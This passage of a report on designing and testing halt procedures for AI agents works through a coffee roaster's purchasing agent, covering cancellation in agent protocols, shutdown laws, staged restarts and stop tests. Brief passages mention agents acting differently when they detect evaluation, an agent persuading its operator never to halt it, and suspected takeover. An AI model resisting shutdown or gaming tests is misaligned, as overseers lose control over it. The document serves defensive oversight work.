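If the order gives no reason, the roaster could treat it as a case of unexplained behaviour, because the separate program can protect the coffee without relying on the agent's judgement. If the roaster has no such program, the agent should stop and the head of purchasing should make the trade.

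The reason for the halt may also change during the wind-down. Suppose the head of purchasing halts the agent because of a new supplier, and 20 seconds later the agent tries to email its logins to an unknown address. The harness should immediately switch to a hard stop. The harness can tighten the limits by itself, but only a new signed order should loosen them.

If someone may have taken control of the agent, the head of purchasing should check the purchase with the broker and the coffee seller before selling any futures. An intruder who also had access to the harness could have added a false purchase to the log, and selling futures against coffee that did not exist would create a new risk. The check might take another ten minutes, during which a fall of $10 per tonne would cost the roaster $1,000.

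## The case for specifying halt behaviour in advance

A harness can limit a wind-down only if someone has set the limits before the halt order arrives. A halt specification is a written statement, made before the agent runs, of what happens on a halt order. The argument for writing one consists of six claims:

1. Halt orders can arrive at any moment.
2. At some moments, simply ending the agent leaves a situation that is unsafe or whose status nobody knows.
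3. People then have too little time, information or trust in the agent to work out a good response.
4. If nobody has chosen a response, the default behaviour of the software components determines it.
5. A response chosen beforehand can also limit what the agent begins, so that a safe halt stays possible.
6. Other people can plan around a response they know about.

If these claims hold and a halt specification costs less than the harm it prevents, the roaster should have one before its agent buys anything.

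### Halts at awkward moments

Suppose the roaster's agent works eight hours a day, and for 12 minutes of that time it holds coffee it has bought but not yet hedged with futures. A halt order at a random time in the working day has a 2.5% chance of falling in that gap. Over 40 such orders, the chance that at least one does is about 64%.

The head of purchasing is more likely to look at the agent, and to stop it, just after a large purchase, so the timing of real halt orders is not random. If one halt order in five is a reaction to a purchase that the agent has not yet protected, the chance that any given halt order arrives while a purchase is unprotected rises to 22%. After three halt orders, this will more likely than not have happened at least once.

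Some halts can wait. If the company is only replacing the agent with a newer one, the head of purchasing can let it finish its trades first. But an order to halt at the next quiet moment works only if someone has defined "quiet" and set a deadline for reaching it. Other agents can halt at any time without causing problems. For an agent that only reads a server's disk use, the specification can be a single sentence telling it to end the process and report.

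### Deciding under pressure

Knight Capital's staff had no procedure for halting their faulty router, and one of their improvised repairs made the problem worse. *The Law of Stop* offers broader evidence. Perez used two language models to classify 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm and found no stop in 972 of them, or about 80%. In 340 of these, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but the technology or legal authority for it was missing.

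In 30 of the 35 cases where the system was an agent and a stop was possible but missing, the gap was technical. Nobody can build a missing stop mechanism during an incident, so this finding supports preparing early. However, only six of those 30 systems were software agents, and most of the rest were vehicles and robots. Perez also warns that the models' judgements about autonomy were among the least reliable.

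People also need to know that a stop exists and that they may use it. In February 2026, an escalator at a station near Boston trapped a man by his clothing. According to Perez, riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders of the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. The campaign may have helped, but so may news coverage of the first accident.

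The person on the spot may judge better than someone who wrote a rule months earlier, which is a good reason not to settle everything in advance. The head of purchasing may know that a buyer is already waiting for the coffee, which would make the futures unnecessary. But a specification can be limited to the first few minutes. It could have the harness block new purchases and sell futures for 75 tonnes, which brings the coffee within the overnight limit, and leave the remaining decisions to the head of purchasing, who would then have more time to make them.

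Judgement under pressure can also favour carrying on. Airline pilots are supposed to abandon a landing and try again if their approach is unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast. According to a Flight Safety Foundation project cited by Perez, they do so in only about 3% of unstable approaches. Pilots may have corrected some of the other 97%, so continuing was not necessarily a bad decision in every case. But the figure still shows that a written rule can have little effect when someone has to choose to follow it in a busy moment. The urgent steps in a halt specification should therefore start automatically.

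### What "cancel" means in agent protocols

Agents connect to tools and to each other through shared protocols, so a halt order often becomes a series of cancel messages. In protocol documents, "must" marks a requirement, "should" marks a recommendation that a developer can set aside for good reason, and "may" marks an option.

The Model Context Protocol (2026), or MCP, connects agents to tools. Under the version dated 28 July 2026, a server that receives a cancellation should stop processing the request, free the resources it was using and send no response. The draft text on the official MCP site describes cancellation as optional.

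Sending no response makes sense when the caller no longer needs the answer, but after a halt order the roaster does need it. Suppose the agent has sent the packaging order through an MCP tool and the harness cancels the request. The server may have stopped before placing the order, stopped just after placing it, or ignored the cancellation. The harness receives no response in any of these cases, so it can't tell whether the server placed the order.

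The confirmation can also be lost after it arrives. Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* says that the protocol's toolkit for the Ruby programming language does not forcibly end a running tool. Long-running tools are expected to check for a cancellation and exit early, and a tool that never checks will run to the end. If a tool returns its result after a cancellation, the server withholds the response. The supplier could therefore accept the $40,000 order and confirm it to the tool, and the server would withhold the confirmation because someone had halted the agent.

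The effect of a halt also depends on how the agent connects to its tools. Under one draft of the Model Context Protocol, a server that an agent reaches over the web must treat a disconnection as a cancellation, while a tool running as a local program needs an explicit message. A hard stop that kills the harness would therefore cancel a web request, but the local tool would get no message. A brief network failure could also cancel a web request that nobody wanted to stop, such as a sale of futures.

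Other designs give the caller more information. The November version of the Model Context Protocol (2025) has a separate method for cancelling long-running tasks, which returns the task's final state. The Agent Client Protocol, which connects coding agents to code editors, lets the recipient answer a cancelled request with an explicit error, and the caller may wait for that answer.

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for handing tasks to other agents. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* says that it is meant for agents that may have no access to each other's internal state. The caller therefore depends on the status the other agent reports. According to Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1*, if the agent supports cancelling, a caller that cancels a task should expect no more updates about it.

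Companies that implement A2A warn users that "canceled" may not mean the work was stopped. Agno's *Cancel Agent Task* says that the status acknowledges the intention to cancel and does not prove that the worker has stopped. Redpanda's *rpk ai agent a2a task cancel* says that cancellation is cooperative and that the agent may already have finished. In Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, "canceled" is also a final state, and a caller that tries to subscribe to updates on such a task gets an error. If the freight sub-agent ran on a service that combined these behaviours, the roaster could see "canceled" while the sub-agent was still sending offers to the carrier, and would be unable to subscribe to updates on the task.

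A halt specification can close this gap without changing the protocols. It could require every tool that spends money to store its outcome under an idempotency key, and give the harness a separate way to look up that outcome after a cancellation.

### What harnesses do by default

Harnesses have defaults of their own. Joshi observes that developers make most of a harness's decisions in code and rarely write them down. Joshi tested ten other harnesses by hand and compared how they behave. The comparison is weak evidence, because it rests on recollection, without versions or dates, and deals only partly with stopping. Even so, some of the differences would affect a halt:

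- When a model's reply breaks off without a stated reason, some harnesses request it again. Others keep the partial text and continue from there. Cutting off the model's reply would therefore not reliably stop either kind.
- Some harnesses treat the model as silent after about 30 seconds. One signals a delay with a change of colour after 10 seconds, and another shows a message after 60.
- Of five harnesses whose approval requests Joshi examined, four wait for an answer without any time limit.
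- Two harnesses tell the model whether a stopped call never ran, did not finish or met with a refusal.

None of the harnesses with a "most permissive" mode kept the agent in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what its commands can reach, while that mode was on. A user who turned on such a mode for convenience would also have removed a limit on what might need cleaning up after a halt.

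If the roaster moved its agent to a different harness, the agent's behaviour after a halt order could change, even with the same model and instructions. Nobody at the company would have chosen this change, and they might discover it only during a halt.

### Cases that nobody foresaw

Unforeseen cases are a reason to add a general rule to the specification, such as blocking new actions, preserving the log and phoning the head of purchasing whenever none of the listed cases fits. As critics of detailed rules point out, no list covers everything. The coffee exchange might suspend trading, or the packaging supplier might go bankrupt with the order in its queue. Without a general rule, the component defaults apply in such cases, just as they would with no specification.

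A more serious worry is that a specification creates false confidence. Staff who think the document covers every commitment may not look for one it misses. The roaster can reduce this risk by having someone check the log against outside records after each halt, even if every listed step succeeded.

### What laws and standards require

Only seven of the forty laws, standards and company frameworks in *The Law of Stop* contain a binding requirement to stop something or to be able to stop it, and some of the provisions Perez counted are not yet in force. Three of the seven laws apply to an AI system in operation, and the others target a service or its use. None of them sets the order in which to carry out a stop, so component defaults matter more than they would if laws prescribed a detailed halt procedure.

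| Law or proposal | What it provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | High-risk systems need a stop button or similar procedure that brings them to a halt in a safe state | What a safe state is and how to reach it |
| South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of a central government agency may request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body | How the shutdown should work |
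| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system | The order of the steps and what to preserve |
| China's 2026 measures on human-like AI services | On finding a major security threat, a provider must limit or stop the service and store the relevant records | The order of the steps |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US bill, not enacted) | Large developers would have to be able to stop a model's output, end access, suspend a pattern of use and shut the system down | The order of the measures |

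South Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, mentions emergency shutdown only in a provision that funds research into how to implement it. So lawmakers had created the power to request a shutdown before anyone had settled what a shutdown involves.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a halt specification. Before anyone uses the system, the provider (the company that supplies it) must assess the oversight measures in its technical documentation and describe them in the instructions for use. But the provider of a purchasing agent would not know which futures the roaster trades or who else can sell them, so the roaster would have to write that part. The Act probably would not require the roaster to do so, because ordinary purchasing is not one of the uses it lists as high-risk.

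The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order measures after a defined incident. When the Secretary orders a stop, developers would have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and telemetry (the records of how the system ran). Perez notes that no other American proposal includes such a duty. These records would help investigators study what the model did, but they might not show whether a packaging supplier had accepted an order, because that information might exist only in the supplier's system.

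China's duty to store "relevant records" is broader but covers a narrower group of services, those that imitate human interaction, such as companion chatbots. The same measures require providers to set security requirements in advance for ending a service and to notify users before it ends. Both duties would also be useful for business agents.

The law is much more detailed on chemical plants. American rules require written operating procedures and assign emergency shutdown to qualified operators. A federal court can halt an operation that puts workers in imminent danger, but its order cannot bar the people needed to stop the work safely.

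California's legislature passed S.B. 1047 in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The bill would have applied some of this thinking to AI by requiring developers of the largest models to describe in advance the conditions for a full shutdown and to consider whether shutting down could disrupt critical infrastructure.

Engineers can also turn to IEEE 7009, a 2024 standard on the fail-safe design of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. It covers how to develop fail-safe mechanisms and test how well they work. The roaster can use it to check its design, but because the standard is general, the roaster still has to supply its own price limits, deadlines and contacts.

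### What AI developers' own documents contain

The safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI mainly concern when to delay or withhold a model. According to Perez, none of them provides for halting a model that is already running. Microsoft's 2022 *Responsible AI Standard* is more practical because it has developers describe how to roll a system back, how to turn features off and how long each step takes to reach every place the system runs. Perez points out that this assumes the system can be interrupted but does not require anyone to build that ability.

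OpenAI's Model Spec is a published document about how the company's models should behave. Versions from 2025 onwards cover agents that work for long periods with little supervision. Under these versions, the user and the agent should first agree on the scope of the work, which must include the acceptable side effects and a shutdown timer, a time by which the agent must stop unless someone with authority renews its permission.

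Like the leases described earlier, this kind of timer can run out between the coffee purchase and the sale of the futures. The scope would therefore need the same rule about leaving enough time for both.

The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 generally favours judgement over fixed rules, but its guidance on timing is fairly specific. Claude should ideally raise concerns before it starts a task rather than abandon the task midway, because an incomplete action can do more harm than either finishing or never starting. The constitution compares this to a surgeon, who should decline a doubtful operation rather than stop halfway through. If Claude notices that no human is aware a process is running, it may bring the process to an orderly close or ask for human attention.

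This guidance concerns Claude's own doubts about a task and does not entitle it to keep working after a legitimate order to stop. The constitution separately asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to shut it down. The advice on timing fits the reachability condition, which also applies before the agent acts. "Orderly close" still needs a definition, which only the roaster can provide.

### Limiting what the agent begins

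Once the agent has bought 100 tonnes of coffee in one lot, the roaster can choose only among the options that remain. A rule written before the purchase could have required four protected lots, as in the reachability condition described above, and could also have affected which suppliers the agent used.

Suppose one packaging supplier charges $40,000 and accepts no cancellations. Another charges $40,400, and its system will cancel any order with a given idempotency key, even if the order has not reached it yet. If unwanted packaging would cost the roaster $8,000, the extra $400 is worth paying when the chance of needing to cancel exceeds 5%. The chance is probably lower for routine orders, so the specification might require a cancellable supplier only for large or unusual purchases.

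Arrangements with other companies are much easier to make before a halt than during one. Perez gives the example of Conficker, a malicious program that began spreading in 2008. Containing it required cooperation among antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organisations that manage web addresses. One participant later recalled that nobody could force a member of the group to do anything, because the member would leave. Perez therefore recommends that every party needed to carry out a stop agree to a binding interruption plan before deployment.

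The roaster has little power over its model provider, but it can ask smaller partners for specific commitments. Its contract with a freight carrier could require the carrier to suspend negotiations with the agent when a named member of staff calls. Without such a clause, the carrier might reasonably insist that an offer from the agent still stood.

### A drone that loses its radio link

Drone operators have a well-developed way of specifying behaviour in advance. When a drone loses its radio link and the pilot can no longer send it instructions, it follows a lost-link procedure that the operator programmed before the flight. It might fly to a set point, circle there while the pilot tries to restore the link, and then return along a known route to land.

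In the United States, operators of larger drones describe this procedure to aviation authorities when they apply to fly in shared airspace. A drone with a transponder can also broadcast the code 7400 to tell air traffic controllers that it has lost its link. Controllers then know where the drone is likely to go and can keep other aircraft out of its way. The route doesn't have to be the best one, because controllers mainly need to predict it.

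The roaster can give its partners something similar. Each freight offer could include the sentence "This offer lapses if you have not received our written confirmation by 17:00" and a phone number. If someone halted the agent at 15:00, the carrier would know when the offer ended and whom to call, even if nobody at the roaster told them about the halt. Without that sentence, the carrier could not tell whether a silent agent was busy, halted or still interested.

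An agent's owner, unlike a drone's, can usually still reach it or its accounts, so a predictable procedure is less essential for agents in general. It matters most after a hard stop, when the agent cannot answer questions from the people it was dealing with.

A procedure is also useless to others if the machine does not carry it out. In August 2010, a US Navy helicopter drone lost contact with its operators during a test flight in Maryland. It was programmed to return, but it flew into restricted airspace near Washington before the operators regained control. The Navy blamed a software fault. Controllers who relied on the planned route would have looked for the drone in the wrong place.

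### When a fixed rule does harm

People can rely on a rule only if it usually holds, but that consistency makes the rule dangerous in situations it does not fit. The Cruise taxi that dragged a pedestrian was applying a rule for side collisions to a different kind of situation. A halt specification could do similar damage if it required the agent to sell futures every time, even when the seller had already cancelled the coffee purchase.

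It helps to attach a check to each automatic step. Before selling futures, the harness could confirm with the broker and the coffee seller that the coffee is still unprotected. If their answers conflict, it would alert a person and make no trade. An authorised person should also be able to override the specification with a signed, logged order. Letting the agent make exceptions would defeat the purpose, because a faulty agent may misjudge when one is justified.

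People can also exploit a known rule. A trader who knew that a halt would make a company sell a large holding could sell first and buy back more cheaply. Selling the roaster's 75 tonnes would hardly move the coffee market, but selling a position the size of Knight Capital's could move prices. Companies can avoid most of this risk by telling partners only what they need, such as deadlines and contacts, and keeping planned trades private.

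Attackers may try to change the procedure itself. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware built to reprogram the controllers responsible for a safe shutdown. They found it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. The roaster should therefore keep its halt specification, and the program that carries it out, where neither the agent nor anyone using the agent's credentials can alter them.

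### What a specification costs

Someone has to write the halt specification, test it and keep it up to date. Let C be the yearly cost of this work and n the expected number of halts per year. If an average halt costs L₀ without a specification and L₁ with one, the specification is worthwhile when:

> n · (L₀ − L₁) > C

Suppose the work costs the roaster $6,000 a year and reduces the average cost of a halt from $2,500 to $1,000. The specification then pays for itself if the company halts its agent more than four times a year. For an agent that only drafts product descriptions, L₀ may be close to zero, and a specification longer than a sentence or two would be a waste.

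Averages based on a few ordinary halts can be misleading because they may not include a rare disaster. If one unprepared halt in 100 costs $200,000, that risk alone adds $2,000 to L₀. Companies with several agents can share the general parts of the specification, such as the order in which to disable watchdogs and revoke credentials, and write only the commitments separately for each agent.

Maintenance is easy to neglect because an outdated specification causes no trouble until someone needs it. If the roaster changes brokers and nobody updates the login that the closing program uses, the specification will still include a sale of futures within a minute, but the sale will fail.

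## A worked halt specification and how to test it

The roaster's halt specification has a set of general rules and a list of end states for items (A) to (G). The harness and the shutdown controller carry out the automatic steps, outside the model's control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends shutdown mechanisms of this kind, which work outside an agent's reasoning loop. It also makes whoever controls the agent's execution environment responsible for halting the agent and, when necessary, reverting its effects. That may be the company using the agent, the platform provider or both. The roaster rents its servers, so the specification has to name the responsible party, and it names the roaster.

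| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who may order a halt | The head of purchasing or either of two named deputies. Any employee may block new purchases for ten minutes. |
| How the harness checks the order | It verifies the signature and the task's identifier without consulting the model. It ignores halt orders in anything the agent reads, such as an invoice. |
| Routine halt | For a change of plan or a freeze on changes. The agent carries out the wind-down but leaves frozen systems alone. |
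| Protective halt | For an exceeded budget, unexplained behaviour or no stated reason. The agent gets a hard stop, and a closing program with its own login carries out the wind-down. |
| Security halt | For a suspected takeover. The agent gets a hard stop, and a person with a separate login carries out the wind-down. |
| Safe state | At most 25 tonnes of coffee are unprotected, nothing can start new work, and the log is intact. The roaster must reach this state within 15 minutes and can leave it until 10:00 the next morning. |
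| Order of steps in a routine halt | Block new work, look up dependent processes, set the watchdog's "halted" marker, suspend the nightly job, cancel the sub-agent, let the agent take its permitted actions, end the agent, revoke its credentials, verify, report. |
| Order of steps after a hard stop | Revoke the credentials, set the marker, end the agent and the sub-agent, suspend the nightly job, protect the coffee, contact partners, verify, report. |
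| Permitted actions | In a routine halt, the agent may sell futures for up to 75 tonnes, send the carrier a standard message and write a handover note, once each. After a hard stop, it may do nothing. |
| Time limit | In a routine halt, the harness refuses new actions after 50 seconds and ends the agent after 60. |
| If a step fails | The controller continues with the next step and phones the head of purchasing and both deputies. If a sale of futures has no known outcome, someone asks the broker before anyone sells again. If the marker cannot be set, the controller revokes the credentials before it ends the agent. If the exchange has suspended trading, the roaster holds the coffee until one of the three decides otherwise. |
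| Handover report | The harness writes it from the log. It gives the reason for the halt, every action taken since, and the status, evidence, responsible person and deadline for each item. The agent's own note is attached and marked as unverified. |
| Restart | The head of purchasing and an engineer must both approve it, under the conditions below. |

The end states use the dates of the earlier timeline, in which the halt order comes on a Tuesday at 15:00.

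| Item | End state | Responsible | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A) Packaging order | The supplier has confirmed or cancelled PKG-118. Until then, finance treats the $40,000 as spent. | Head of purchasing | Wednesday 10:00 |
| (B) Coffee | Someone has sold futures for 75 tonnes, and the head of purchasing has decided about the other 25. | Whoever carries out the wind-down, then the head of purchasing | 15 minutes, then Wednesday 10:00 |
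| (C) Café's price | A named salesperson holds the price and reads the agent's mailbox. | Salesperson | Friday |
| (D) Stock records | All 1,000 records are finished, or the first 400 are restored. | Engineer | Before the nightly job next runs |
| (E) Freight | The sub-agent has ended, and the carrier knows that its latest offer is withdrawn and whom to call. | Logistics clerk | Tuesday 17:00 |
| (F) Nightly job | The job is suspended until (D) is settled. | Head of purchasing | Thursday 02:00 |
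| (G) Watchdog | The "halted" marker is set. | Shutdown controller | Before the agent ends |

With two deputies, the agent may buy more coffee at once. In the earlier calculation, the head of purchasing could respond in time on 90% of occasions, too few to allow an unprotected purchase of 100 tonnes. If the controller phones three people who each respond in time on 90% of occasions, at least one does so on 99.9%. Multiplying this by the 99.5% chance that the sale then goes through gives 99.4%, just above the required 99%. The calculation assumes that when one person is unavailable, the others are no more likely to be unavailable too. If all three attend the same trade fair, the agent should go back to buying in protected lots of 25 tonnes.

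### A routine halt and a hard stop, minute by minute

Both runs start with the same seven open items. One is a routine halt after a change of plan, and the other is a hard stop after a suspected takeover. The times are invented, as in the earlier timeline.

| Time | Routine halt | Hard stop |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 15:00:00 | The harness accepts the signed order and blocks new work. | The harness accepts the signed order and revokes the agent's credentials. |
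| 15:00:02 | The controller sets the "halted" marker and suspends the nightly job. | The controller sets the marker, ends the agent and the sub-agent, and suspends the nightly job. |
| 15:00:05 | The controller cancels the sub-agent. | The controller phones the head of purchasing and both deputies. |
| 15:00:30 | The broker's and the coffee seller's systems confirm the purchase, and the agent sells futures for 75 tonnes. | The coffee is still unprotected. |
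| 15:00:40 | The agent sends the carrier the standard message and writes its note. | The carrier has heard nothing. |
| 15:01:00 | The harness ends the agent and revokes its credentials. | |
| 15:02 | A check finds nothing running that should have stopped. | A check finds the same. |
| 15:03 | The head of purchasing receives the handover report. | The head of purchasing phones the broker and the coffee seller to check that the purchase is real. |
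| 15:12 | | The head of purchasing sells futures for 75 tonnes. |
| 15:20 | The salesperson takes over the mailbox and the café's price. | The logistics clerk phones the carrier and withdraws the latest offer. |
| 15:30 | The engineer finishes the 600 stock records from the log. | The engineer copies the log and starts comparing it with the warehouse's own counts. |
| 15:40 | The supplier's system accepts the packaging order. | The supplier's system accepts the packaging order. |
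| 16:00 | The head of purchasing finds PKG-118 in the supplier's system, keeps it, accepts 25 unprotected tonnes overnight and switches the nightly job back on. | The head of purchasing learns of PKG-118 by phone, keeps it and accepts 25 unprotected tonnes overnight. The salesperson finds the agent's original email to the café and takes over the promise. |
| Wednesday 11:00 | | The engineer finds no false entries and finishes the stock records. The head of purchasing switches the nightly job back on. |

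The hard stop ends the agent 58 seconds sooner but leaves the coffee unprotected for another eleven and a half minutes. If the price falls as fast as in the earlier timeline, the 100 tonnes lose about $67 in value before the sale of futures in the routine halt and $1,600 in the hard stop. Most of the later delay arises because the engineer can't trust the log. The engineer can use it to finish the stock records within half an hour after a change of plan, but after a suspected takeover has to compare both the records and the log with what is on the shelves, because someone may have falsified either one.

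The supplier accepts the packaging order at 15:40 in both runs, as it did without a specification, because the order was already in the supplier's queue when the halt began.

### Restarting the agent

Restarting is the least developed part of the rules on stopping AI. None of the forty laws, policies and company frameworks surveyed in *The Law of Stop* fully explains when a stopped system may resume. Perez cites the staged return of Claude Fable 5 as an example of a structured restart. The model was withdrawn because of a method of bypassing its safeguards. Anthropic trained a classifier, a program that sorts requests, to block that method before the model became available worldwide again on 1 July 2026.

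*Safe AI Evaluation* sets two conditions for resuming a test, a checked configuration and a review of any saved state that the new run will reuse. The roaster's specification applies both and adds some of its own:

- After a hard stop, someone has found and fixed the cause, or has cut the agent's access so far that the same fault could do little harm.
- Each of the seven items is closed or belongs to a named person, and the agent's new instructions list the ones it must leave alone.
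- An engineer has reviewed the agent's saved instructions, memory and scheduled jobs.
- The agent receives new credentials.
- The configuration that is about to run has passed the stop tests described below.

The agent should start a new task with the handover report as background, because resuming the old one could repeat finished work. *Airlock* (2026), a paper on containing faults in groups of agents, reports that replaying from a checkpoint in the CrewAI agent framework runs every later task again. If the roaster restarted its agent this way, the agent could order the packaging a second time under a new key.

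After a hard stop, the agent returns in stages. It has read-only access for a day, then a limit of $1,000 per order for a week, and then its old limits. Two people have to approve the restart because the head of purchasing has to do the agent's work in the meantime and so has a reason to hurry.

### Card S2: stopping at every phase

Engineers can test the stop itself fairly thoroughly, and Joshi's card S2, "A stop that is true everywhere", sets out how. Its invariant, the condition that should hold after every stop, has five clauses:

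- **(a)** After the harness accepts a stop, no tool starts and the harness creates no new request to the model. *Tested.*
- **(b)** The harness withdraws every open approval request. *Tested.*
- **(c)** The agent's sub-agents stop and say who stopped them. *Tested.*
- **(d)** The model later hears only what is true about the stop. *Open.*
- **(e)** The harness's process ends with its stated exit code, after running its session-end hooks. *Open.*

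An exit code is a number that other programs can use to determine how a process ended. A hook is a program the user has set to run at a fixed point, such as the end of a session. "Tested" means that a test of the clause in Joshi's own harness found no counterexample, and "Open" means that the clause is unresolved or false. Clauses (d) and (e) are false in that harness. In the interruption test described earlier, the harness misreported the command as aborted and later ended with exit code 0, which by convention means success.

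To test a stop at a chosen moment, Joshi replaces the model with a scripted provider, a program that returns prepared replies and can hold a request open. The tester then stops the harness in each of six phases:

1. before it sends a request to the model
2. while the model's reply is arriving
3. while an approval request is open
4. during a slow hook
5. while a tool is running
6. while it waits to retry a failed request.

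Phases 3 and 4 are prone to races, which are faults that appear only when two events happen in a particular order, so the procedure repeats each phase thirty times. After every stop, the test checks that no new tool or request has started, that no process started by the harness is still alive, that each interrupted call has the right kind of message, that the exit code is correct and that the hooks ran. It orders requests by sequence number because a request sent in the same millisecond as the stop could otherwise be counted as coming after it.

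Joshi's harness still has faults despite these tests. One stop test failed once in ten grouped runs, and Joshi found no cause. In 15 of 88 runs in a separate self-assessment, processes started by tools were still alive one second after the harness exited. Joshi did not measure how long they lasted.

The roaster would need to repeat phase 5 for each type of tool. According to *Airlock*, two other frameworks, AutoGen and the OpenAI Agents SDK, can cancel asynchronous tools, which let other work continue while they run. Neither can stop a synchronous tool, which holds up the program until it finishes. CrewAI has no stop or cancel function, only limits on time and the number of steps. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes seven points in an agent's loop where a control system should be able to interrupt the agent, and specifies the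 state to preserve at each. Preserving state would be a useful addition to card S2, whose test does not check whether the log survives the stop.

Card S2 covers the agent and its sub-agents but not commitments, so the roaster should add a clause requiring that each of items (A) to (G) has reached its end state or has a responsible person and a deadline. A full set of tests covers three kinds of halt in each of six phases. It takes 192 runs if each kind of halt is tested thirty times in each of the two phases prone to races and once in each of the other four. Joshi's scripted tests replace the computer's clock with a simulated one, which cuts minutes of waiting to milliseconds and makes a set of this size practical.

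Joshi plants small mistakes in a copy of the program and checks that the tests catch them, because a test that cannot fail is worthless. The roaster could delete the line that sets the "halted" marker and see whether any test detects the new copy of the agent. It should also test the harness in the mode it uses every day. Joshi's harness can run in two modes, and the default tests covered only one. In the other, 32 recorded results and six test files had been failing unnoticed.

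### Injecting faults

Card S2 tests a stop on a working system, but a halt order may also arrive during a failure. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of communication faults between agents, explains that many such faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for on a live system. Fault injection causes them deliberately, at a chosen point.

For the roaster, the injected faults could include these:

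- **The supplier accepts the packaging order, but its reply is lost.** The test passes if PKG-118 appears on the list of unknowns and the supplier ends up with one order.
- **The broker takes 45 seconds to confirm the sale of futures.** The harness has ended the agent by then. The test passes if the broker's answer reaches the handover report and nobody sells again.
- **The controller cannot set the "halted" marker.** The test passes if any new copy of the agent has no working login.
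- **The sub-agent ignores the request to cancel.** The test passes if the controller ends its process anyway.

One lesson for such tests from Xu's study of interrupted tool calls is to count effects independently of the agent's log. Xu's target system kept its own record of every change, so the study could detect changes missing from the agent's log. The roaster needs a stand-in supplier that counts the orders it receives.

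The other is to confirm that each fault occurred. In Xu's first round, 500 trials on each of two platforms were meant to involve a lost or delayed reply, but no direct record showed which had happened, if either had. Xu counted all these trials as unknown and ran a new set with receipts for each fault. Without such receipts, the roaster could pass a test only because the fault never happened.

The trials also need to vary. Xu ran 7,513 trials on each platform, but they all came from 24 constructed cases. The roaster would learn more from testing halts with different combinations of open items than from halting the same coffee purchase a thousand times.

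### Drills on the live system

A drill on the live system is needed to check whether the deputies' phone numbers are correct and whether the closing program's login still works with a new broker, because tests with stand-ins cannot show either. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces chaos engineering, the practice of deliberately causing failures in working systems, to a set of Netflix tools called the Simian Army. It describes itself as the first paper, to its authors' knowledge, to apply the idea systematically to language-model agents, so there is little experience with halt drills to draw on.

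The roaster could hold a drill every three months, at a time when all its coffee is protected. The head of purchasing gives a real halt order, and the harness ends the agent, revokes its credentials and phones the deputies. The closing program logs in to the live brokerage account but places its trade in the broker's test system. The packaging supplier and the carrier agree beforehand to take part. The deputies know that drills happen but not when, because the drill also tests whether they answer.

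A few drills give only a rough estimate of how often a deputy will answer. If a deputy answers in nine drills out of ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%. Drills are better at finding faults that a single attempt reveals, such as an expired password.

A fault in the wind-down during a drill could leave the roaster without an agent on a busy day, so the roaster should run the scripted tests first and have a person ready to take over purchasing.

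### The independent verifier

After a halt, something other than the program that carried out the shutdown should check that everything has stopped, because that program may repeat its own mistakes when checking. In *Safe AI Evaluation*, Lu assigns this check to an independent verifier, which looks for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access. Neither the agent nor the shutdown controller can change the verifier's criteria or records.

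This is more feasible than it may sound, because checking a narrow condition is often easier than doing the work. The verifier doesn't need to understand coffee prices to see whether a process is running. For the roaster, it could do the following:

- **Running processes:** list every process on the roaster's servers and compare the list with the programs that should be there, including ones missing from the register.
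- **Pending tasks:** look for scheduled jobs, queued messages and open approval requests that belong to the agent.
- **Remaining access:** try a harmless request, such as reading a price list, with each revoked login, and confirm that the service refuses it.

The roaster's verifier should check ten seconds after the stop, two minutes after it and again the next morning. A check after one second might report processes that are about to end by themselves, while a check after 30 seconds would miss a watchdog that restarts the agent after 60.

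Lu adds that verification should not delay an urgent stop, and that any relevant configuration change calls for a new check. A successful result confirms only the conditions the verifier checked. In both runs, the verifier finds nothing running at 15:02, although the packaging order is still waiting in the supplier's queue.

### What the tests cannot show

A stand-in supplier behaves as the roaster's engineers expect suppliers to. If the engineers have not thought of a queue that releases an order 40 minutes late, their tests will not include one. The verifier also cannot look inside a real supplier's systems. A test order, placed by arrangement, would show how one supplier handles a cancellation on one day, but the supplier could change its software the following week.

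Rare timings are also hard to catch. Suppose a race makes a stop fail with probability *p*. The chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* independent runs is:

> 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Thirty runs have about a 96% chance of catching a race that occurs 10% of the time, but only a 26% chance of catching one that occurs 1% of the time. The roaster would need about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of catching the rarer fault. Even then, the timings on a test computer may differ from those on a busy server.

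An agent may also behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. *ShutdownMod* used two other language models to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. Transcripts of standard software tasks averaged 0.92 even before the shutdown request. Recorded sessions with real developers averaged 0.43 before the request and 0.79 after it, close to the 0.81 average for a separate set of transcripts from real use. The roaster should therefore build its tests from its agent's own past sessions. But these scores are other models' estimates, and may not match what the agent under test can detect.

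This problem affects only tests with a real model. Tests with a scripted provider check the harness, which should enforce its limits whatever the agent does. The roaster needs a real model mainly to test whether its agent uses the 60 seconds of a routine halt well. If the agent sells the futures in every test but not in a real halt, the closing program or a person still has to make the sale.

*ShutdownMod* also leaves out what happens before the halt order, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to halt it would pass. Checking the agent's messages to the head of purchasing for such persuasion would help, but it is unlikely to appear in a short test.

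### Measuring a halt

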